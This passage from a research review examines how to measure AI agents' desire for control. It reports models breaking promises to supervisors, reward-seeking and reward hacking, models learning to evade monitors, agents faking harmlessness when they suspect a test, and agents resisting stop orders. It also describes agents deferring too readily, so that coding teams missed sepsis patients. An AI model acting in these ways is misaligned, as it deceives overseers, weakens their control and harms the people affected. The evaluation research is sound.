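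| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.0, 2.0 |

Training reproduced at least 95 per cent of the increase in power-seeking that the instruction caused, and all four models stayed fluent. Steering vectors did worse on Qwen3-4B. One raised power-seeking only to 2.8 and cut fluency to 1.2, while the best raised power-seeking to 3.8 but cut fluency to 1.7. The loss of fluency therefore depends on the method as well as the trait.

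Fluency is a very limited measure of ability, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A model can write smoothly and still get its sums wrong, and their other experiments show that Cortex can damage such abilities. They also used it to teach GPT-OSS-20B from its experience of simulated household tasks. The version that adjusts existing connections made the model very good at those tasks, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 36.1 per cent, and its mathematics score fell from 71.4 per cent to zero. The version that adds connections did much less harm, leaving the MMLU score at 82.7 per cent.

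The additions that made GPT-OSS-20B power-seeking were much smaller, about an eighth of the size for the version that had done the damage. They probably did less harm too, but finding out would require the same tests of knowledge and mathematics.

### How a trait can spread without being the target

Companies don't normally train models to want power. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually an automated process) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to describe how this can also spread traits that the grader doesn't reward. In its simplest form, the equation is

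Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more reinforcement. Δz̄ is the resulting change in the share of attempts that show the trait.

Suppose an agent takes extra permissions in 20 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, and training reinforces each kind in proportion to its success. The covariance between taking extra permissions and succeeding is 0.048. Dividing it by the average success rate, 0.66, gives a rise of about 7 points in the share of attempts that take extra permissions, to 27 per cent. After five such rounds, the share reaches about 65 per cent, even though the grader checked only whether the task was finished.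 If the extra permissions made no difference to success, the share would stay at 20 per cent, and if they led to more failures, it would fall.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same result in a simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait correlated with quality became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The trait couldn't spread if no action showed it, however useful it might have been.

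Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simplified mathematical model.

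For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 attempts in training. If they are split evenly among ten types of task, a trick that works for only one type can help in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 types, it can help in only ten. Working out what the grader will reward could help in all 10,000 attempts either way. Based on Turner's argument about training, gathering resources first might be another such general strategy, but both pieces of work use seeking reward as their example.

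### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for reward-seeking in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helping users, a model that acts to please the grader behaves like one that acts to help users. They therefore gave models false beliefs in which the grader and users preferred different things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. They trained a second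 copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy tended to use the marks it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

They first tried the method on models they had each trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations.

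Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was uneven and the evidence was mixed in two of the four main evaluations. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, which was about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

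| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at close to the table's 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. Testing it with the documents mainly showed that it would stop if it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

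A later version might simply remember the documents better or reason for longer, which would give it more chance to use them. Højmark and colleagues checked both explanations and found that neither accounted for the change. The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so both results could be right.

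The o3 run presumably increased the model's ability, since that was its purpose. But this doesn't show that ability and reward-seeking are inseparable, because the training could have caused both. If it did, different training might improve the model without making it more concerned with its grader.

What a model practises does seem to matter. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, meaning to get high scores in ways its designers didn't intend. When choosing between two styles of code, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training raised the shift in another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 to 15 points.

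### Wanting reward and wanting power

A model that seeks reward may have no interest in power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions. It would take administrator rights if it expected a higher score for doing so, and leave them alone if it expected a penalty. Someone with a strong power motive would still want the rights despite the penalty.

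*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of reward-seeking that leads to good behaviour. A model sees that it could cheat on a programming test, decides that a grader would probably notice, and does the work properly. Reward-seeking could reduce power-seeking in the same way, at least while the model believes that someone is checking.

Reward-seeking and power-seeking can still be connected. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their method can't distinguish these motives, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker might also try to take over the process that assigns its rewards, which would be seeking power as a means to reward. Redwood Research considers reward-seekers and similar systems easier to defend against than AI systems that scheme for long-term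 goals, but still expects them to pose an enormous risk if they become far more capable than people.

Reinforcement learning may therefore change a model's dispositions as well as its ability. It could increase power-seeking if taking more control helps the model complete training tasks and the grader doesn't penalize it, or reduce power-seeking if the grader penalizes taking control. The o3 results can't show which happened, because Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences the model followed, not how much control it tried to gain.

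### Can training remove the trait and keep the ability?

Developers usually want to reduce power-seeking. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility. Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction, close to the opposite of resisting shutdown. The training used realistic situations in areas such as health and education, but it also improved behaviour in other areas, across dozens of benchmarks. The improvements persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave. These benchmarks measure good behaviour, so they can't show whether the models stayed equally able.

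Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with about 51,000 training attempts. The effect was much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

Penalizing a model when a monitor catches it misbehaving can backfire, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let a model learn from the cheating that a monitor caught, but confined what it learned to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, and the model still learned to do the task properly.

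This is the most direct evidence here that training can build an ability without the unwanted disposition that would otherwise come with it. However, Hu and colleagues used only small models and simple monitors, and they removed cheating rather than power-seeking. Power-seeking may be harder for a monitor to recognize, because a task sometimes requires taking administrator rights.

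## How can a test tell an agent's desire for control from its ability to gain it?

A test can separate an agent's desire for control from its ability to gain it by measuring how accurate the agent is on a set of decisions, then checking whether it takes charge of them more often than its accuracy justifies. Nobody seems to have run a complete test of this kind on AI agents, but researchers have tried several of its parts. The other parts are proposals adapted from experiments with people.

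The main part of the test would be a lead-or-defer task, similar to tasks in which people either decided for their group or left the decision to a vote or a panel of experts. On each trial, the agent gets a problem with a known answer, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel. It can decide for a group of users or hand the decision to a panel, and it knows how often the panel is right. Researchers measure the agent's own accuracy in separate trials with no panel.

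Suppose two agents each take control in 60 per cent of trials.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Panel's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Takes control | 60% | 60% |
| Would take control if it always chose whoever is more accurate | 100% | 0% |
| Error | 40 points too rarely | 60 points too often |
| Accuracy the group gets | 84% | 66% |
| Accuracy the group could have had | 90% | 75% |

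Agent A gives away decisions it should keep, which lowers its group's accuracy by 6 points, while agent B keeps decisions it should give away, which lowers its group's by 9. The two would seem equally keen on control if we counted only how often they took it.

Average accuracy can mislead if some problems are easier than others. If B is right on 90 per cent of easy problems and 45 per cent of hard ones, and a third of the problems are easy, it still averages 60 per cent. But it should now take control of the easy third. Researchers therefore need to make the comparison separately at each level of difficulty.

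### Three numbers instead of one

A simple model extends the comparison to panels of any accuracy:

log-odds of taking control = a + b × (own accuracy − panel accuracy) + c × (others affected).

If P is the chance that the agent takes control, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50 per cent. Accuracies are proportions, so a 15-percentage-point lead counts as 0.15. "Others affected" is 1 if the decision changes other people's results and 0 if it changes only the agent's own score.

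The number a is the agent's pull toward control at equal ability, because it is the only term left when the agent and the panel are equally accurate and nobody else is affected. It describes a tendency in behaviour, which need not involve any feeling. The number b is the agent's sensitivity to competence, or how much more readily it takes control as its advantage over the panel grows. The number c is the effect of responsibility, which is negative for most people.

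If b is 10 and c is 0 for both agents, a must be −1.1 for A and 1.9 for B to produce the rates in the table. Against a panel as accurate as itself, A would take control 25 per cent of the time and B 87 per cent. Dividing a by b expresses the pull in points of accuracy. A takes control half the time when it is 11 points more accurate than the panel, and B does so even when it is 19 points less accurate. If c were −0.6 instead of 0, an agent that took control in 60 per cent of trials when only its own score was at stake would do so in 45 per cent when other people were affected.

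One panel isn't enough to estimate these numbers, because an agent that ignored accuracy could also take control 60 per cent of the time. The next table shows what would happen with three panels.

| Panel's accuracy | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that ignores accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 87% | 87% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

The third agent now stands out, but A and B behave identically with every panel. Researchers couldn't tell the capable, hesitant agent from the weak, eager one without measuring each agent's own accuracy, however many choices they observed.

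B may also be overconfident rather than eager. If it believes it is right 90 per cent of the time, it could have the same value of a as A. Researchers could check by telling B its measured accuracy. If overconfidence was the whole explanation, B should then take control against the 75 per cent panel only about 7 per cent of the time.

Asking agents how confident they are is less reliable, because they may exaggerate to be given the task. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model had access to its true chance of being right on each task and chose what to report to a user, who then decided whether to delegate. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, where its true confidence was low. The model earned a fee when the user delegated, so the fee, rather than a desire for control, may explain the exaggeration.

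Järviniemi and colleagues have already used a model of this form to study AI agents' misbehaviour, with 12 features of the situation in place of accuracy and responsibility. They prefer log-odds to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50 to 54. Their model also gives each AI system a separate starting level, much like *a*, in each scenario. They didn't try to interpret this level as a desire for control because they were mainly interested in what changed behaviour.

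### The closest existing experiment

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models a similar choice. The models predicted real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that a simple rule was right for 91 per cent of applicants with a high credit score. After making a prediction, the model either acted on it or handed the case to a human.

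Every model handed over fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose, so b, as defined above, was positive. But the accuracy at which the models acted half the time varied greatly. It was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, which is hardly better than guessing, and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B would have handed over most cases even at 100 per cent.

Model size didn't predict these thresholds. The larger model was more willing to act in the GPT-5 pair and less willing in the Qwen pair, where the thresholds were 56 per cent for the small model and 81 per cent for the large one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it handed over cases when it had no hint. This confidence was largely unrelated to the model's threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident but still cautious about acting. These results support estimating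 *a* separately from ability and confidence.

A low threshold in this experiment isn't necessarily a desire for control, however. Handing over a case takes up a human's time, and the models usually had no information about how much that time was worth. If a mistake costs R times as much as a handover, acting costs R(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of being right, and a handover costs 1. The agent should therefore act when

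p > 1 − 1/R.

With R = 4, the threshold is 75 per cent. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7 per cent of cases at first, and in 87.1 per cent when given the cost ratio and more time to reason. Training the small Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation raised its rate to nearly 100 per cent, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. A strong preference for being in charge presumably wouldn't disappear so easily, so many of the odd thresholds probably arose because the models hadn't worked out the costs.

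The lead-or-defer test would replace the human with a panel of known accuracy and attach no penalty to handovers. Researchers should also vary who is on the panel, because an agent that distrusts algorithms might refuse to hand control to a panel of them without wanting control in general. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) had language models bet on either a human or an algorithm after seeing ten predictions from each. As the title suggests, the models didn't treat the two consistently.

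The number c is harder to adapt from people to AI agents. A person in an experiment has their own winnings, but an AI agent's score usually matters only because someone else gave it a task. Researchers could compare the agent's decisions when they affect only a practice score with its decisions when they change what four users receive. They would have to infer c from these choices, because what agents say about responsibility seems only weakly related to how they act.

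*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired 800 agents, all running on the same Llama model, in a game where partners shared the results of risky choices. Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who took less account of their partner showed more of this bias (r = −0.25), but among agents the link almost vanished after controlling for the distance between partners' choices (r = −0.04).

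### Taking too little responsibility

If a test penalizes agents only for taking too much control, an agent can get a perfect score by never taking any, which can also do harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, since treating just 27 of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445.

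Single agents mostly put safety first, but teams did so less. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But greater capability didn't consistently widen the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

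Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. A project manager gave each of eight coders one part of the program. The coders were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or to notice that it was missing sick patients. Teams that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the problem.

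Averaged over all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because they didn't assign those behaviours at random, and the explanation worked less well for the news recommender. Their experiments on the teams are stronger evidence. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help.

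A test for power-seeking would probably not have flagged the coders. They stayed within their assigned work, which is often what users want, and still produced a program that missed people who needed treatment. The lead-or-defer test should therefore report errors in both directions, as for agents A and B. Researchers should also tell the agent that it may take control, so that they don't mistake obedience for reluctance. They could then vary how many other agents can make the decision. If an agent takes charge when it is the only one available but not when eight others are available too, a single value of a won't describe its behavior.

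### Why does the agent take control?

An agent with a high value of a could want control for several reasons, and changing the task could help separate them. The simplest change is to make control useless. On some trials, the agent would learn that the panel has already reached the same answer, then choose whether it or the panel makes the decision. Control can't improve the result, so an agent that keeps taking it either likes deciding or does so out of habit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a similar comparison, but with useful and useless shortcuts rather than authority over a decision.

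Researchers could also instruct an agent to maximize its score, then deduct one point each time it decides, on trials where it and the panel are equally accurate. Deciding would then mean giving up something it was told to pursue. As in the experiments where people paid to set a stranger's earnings, a second version should let the agent give up points to get the same result without making the decision, to check whether it only cares about the result.

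*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which five AI agents each decided how many tokens to put into a shared pool, and an elected manager could reward or punish the others. Depending on the version of the game, the manager earned five tokens a round, earned nothing or paid three. When the job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals. When it came with a salary, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 began to offer them too, probably because they wanted the money. GPT-4o never did. The salary raised Claude's deals only from 20 to about 24 per 100 turns, so Claude had some other reason to make them, though not necessarily a liking for authority.

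The game also shows why researchers should measure ability at the job in question. If they had inferred managerial skill from cooperation, they would have misjudged Grok and GPT-4o. Without a manager, Grok put tokens into the pool in only 16 per cent of its turns, but groups managed by Grok earned nearly as much as those managed by Claude. GPT-4o almost always contributed but wasn't among the best elected managers.

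To distinguish a desire for authority over others from a desire for autonomy, researchers could offer an agent two kinds of control. In one version, the agent would make a choice that affects another agent but not itself. In the other, it could decide how to organize its own work, with no effect on anyone else, or leave that decision to the panel. People often want autonomy more than authority over others, but nobody knows whether AI agents do.

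*Value Leakage* (2026) hints that having a choice can matter to AI models. Models had to send money with a tool that always failed, and the researchers counted how often they tried. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried more often when they could pick the recipient than when they were assigned one, even if it was one they picked when given the choice. They may have valued the choice, but they could also have kept going because there was always another recipient to try.

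Finally, a user could ask the agent to hand control back after it has made ten decisions. Azarm and colleagues tried something similar with orders to stop work, but the strongest model often took the orders for a trick. A better version would mix genuine requests, which carry a code the agent can check, with forged ones that carry a wrong code. A careful agent would refuse only the forgeries, while one that wanted to stay in charge would also refuse many of the genuine requests. Some agents might comply only because they rarely interfere with anything. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing how an agent behaves when interference would work and when it can't change the outcome.

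| Part of the test | Tried on AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Acting or handing over at a known accuracy | Yes, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, with a human instead of a panel |
| Deciding for others or only for oneself | Proposal |
| Control that doesn't help | Partly, by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, with shortcuts |
| Control that costs something | Partly, by Seyedin and colleagues, with a manager's job |
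| Authority over others or autonomy | Proposal |
| Handing control back | Partly, by Azarm and colleagues, with orders to stop |

### Measuring the ability to gain influence

Accuracy measures how well an agent decides, but not how well it could gain control if it tried. One candidate measure of that ability is empowerment, a quantity from information theory that describes, in bits, how much an agent's actions determine what happens later. If an agent has four buttons and each reliably opens a different door, it has 2 bits of empowerment. If all four open the same door, it has zero. If it has two buttons, and each opens the intended door three times in four and the other door the rest of the time, it has about 0.19 bits.

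Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it for an agent as

E = average of I(action; later state | current state).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the later state when the current state is already known. Real websites have too many states to count, so Song and colleagues train one program to predict later observations from the current observation alone and another to predict them from the current observation and the action, then compare the programs' scores.

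In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and about −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The method identified the moment when the agent gained access, although nobody had specified that logging in mattered.

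Song and colleagues warn that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. For example, the agent in the shop had to log in to do its job. The measure is also unreliable when agents are confused. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller ones tried to use tools that didn't exist and got many different error messages, which raised their empowerment scores. The measure misses some kinds of influence too, such as changing what other agents believe.

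Song and colleagues calculate empowerment from what the agent does, so it isn't a pure measure of ability either. An agent that could log in but chose not to would score low. One solution would be to run the agent twice in a sealed environment, first with instructions to gain as much control as it can and then with only the ordinary task. The first score would estimate how much control the agent can gain, and the second how much it gains during ordinary work. Researchers would then compare the second score with that of an agent that takes only the access the task needs.

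### Why not just ask the agent?

Questionnaires would take far less work than behavioural tests, but language models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and tests of behaviour such as risk-taking and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable, but hardly changed how often it gave in.

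Other studies also found a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to pick the option that best described how they usually work. They picked their most common behaviour 50.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

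Even a correct answer may not come from self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models predicted how often they would do things like lie under pressure in different situations. Their predictions correlated at 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28. Models also predicted about 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. A model that denies wanting control may therefore just be giving a flattering description of a typical AI assistant.

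More specific questions can predict behaviour better, at least within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game. In three tasks, the average correlation between the answers and what the models did next was 0.40. But for giving in to users, the correlation disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, so the answers had probably influenced the behaviour. Researchers who ask an agent whether it likes to be in charge should therefore do so in a different conversation from the lead-or-defer test.

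*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found better agreement between models' ratings and their choices. When models repeatedly chose one task over another, they had rated their motivation for it an average of 12 points higher in an earlier, separate session. But this could happen if all the models liked the same tasks, in which case another model's ratings might predict the choice just as well.

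Story-writing, which psychologists use to measure n Power in people, might avoid some of these problems. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models characters to play and tested them with new pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences. Pressure to make a good impression shifted the models' questionnaire answers in a consistent direction but had little such effect on the new tests. However, the study judged the tests by whether they recovered the character the model was playing, so it shows that a character affects the responses, not that a model has a motive of its own.

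A model may write about power because it has learned a style. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* suggests that safety training may have the opposite effect, leading models to write conventional stories with little conflict, whatever they do as agents. To test whether the stories measure style, researchers could train one copy of a model to write fiction full of power struggles and another to take control in practical tasks. If only the first copy's stories scored higher for power, and only the second copy took more control in new tasks, the stories would be measuring style.

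### Checking the test on known cases

Before using the lead-or-defer test on ordinary agents, researchers should check that it detects a strong desire for control in agents deliberately given one. Azarm and colleagues did a basic version of this check on their server test by telling models to seek power, and the test detected it every time. But models with such instructions are probably easy to catch. A model fine-tuned to seek power, with no instruction in the prompt, would be a harder case, especially if researchers made several versions with increasingly strong desires for power.

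The test's estimate of *a* should also stay the same when only ability changes. For example, researchers could make an agent more accurate by giving it better information about each problem. The table shows the results a good test should give.

| Change to the agent | Own accuracy | Pull toward control (a) | Sensitivity to competence (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to seek control | Same | Higher | Same |
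| Better information about the problems | Higher | Same | Same |
| Training to compare accuracies | Same | Same | Higher |

If better information also raised a, the measure of the agent's desire for control, then either the test would be measuring ability or the agent wouldn't know how accurate it had become. But training might really change several things at once, so a single unexpected result wouldn't show that the test is bad.

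An agent should also get similar scores when researchers repeat the test in a new conversation with reworded instructions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' implicit biases were almost the same in separate conversations and their honesty was partly stable, but how readily they gave in to users wasn't stable at all. A score that changes that much from one conversation to the next reflects a reaction to the prompt, not a lasting disposition. Scores should also be similar for loans, hotel bookings and medical decisions before anyone describes them as evidence of a general desire for control.

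### Other explanations for a high or low score

An agent that suspects a test may try to look harmless. If it always defers, the lead-or-defer test will catch it, because deferring too often also counts as an error. But a more capable agent could work out the ideal answers and give those. Researchers could make the task look like ordinary work, with the panel's record in a file among other files, and check whether agents behave differently when they mention being tested. The check won't help if an agent notices the test and doesn't mention it.

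Role-play is another problem, because small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In Okada and colleagues' game, agents chose among nine locations, where higher numbers brought more reward and more danger. When playing alone, agents given a cautious character chose location 3.1 on average, while agents using the same model but given a bold character chose 7.2. Calling an agent "the leader" might similarly raise its measured desire for control. The prompt should therefore describe the job in neutral words, and researchers should try several versions.

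Agents may also misread the instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that some apparent resistance to shutdown came largely from ambiguous prompts. To check for this, researchers could ask a separate copy of the agent which option gives it control and who is more accurate, and swap the order of the options between trials. Agents can act on things they have made up, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it started tasks nobody had assigned. If an agent stops taking control when researchers restate the facts just before it chooses, its earlier choices were probably mistakes.

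The way researchers build a test can also produce a false effect. Suppose they keep revising a scenario in which the agent faces a threat until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. The threat may have made no difference. They chose that version partly because its misbehaviour rate happened to be high by chance, so almost any change would tend to lower the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues, who also revised their scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared, reduced this problem by testing their revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

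This is less of a problem for the lead-or-defer test, because taking control of a decision is common and often right. About 400 independent trials against an equally accurate panel would measure an agent's rate of taking control to within 5 percentage points. That many trials would be much less informative about rare and serious acts, such as refusing a genuine order to hand control back. If an agent never refused in 400 trials, its true refusal rate could still be about 0.75 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 trials without a refusal.
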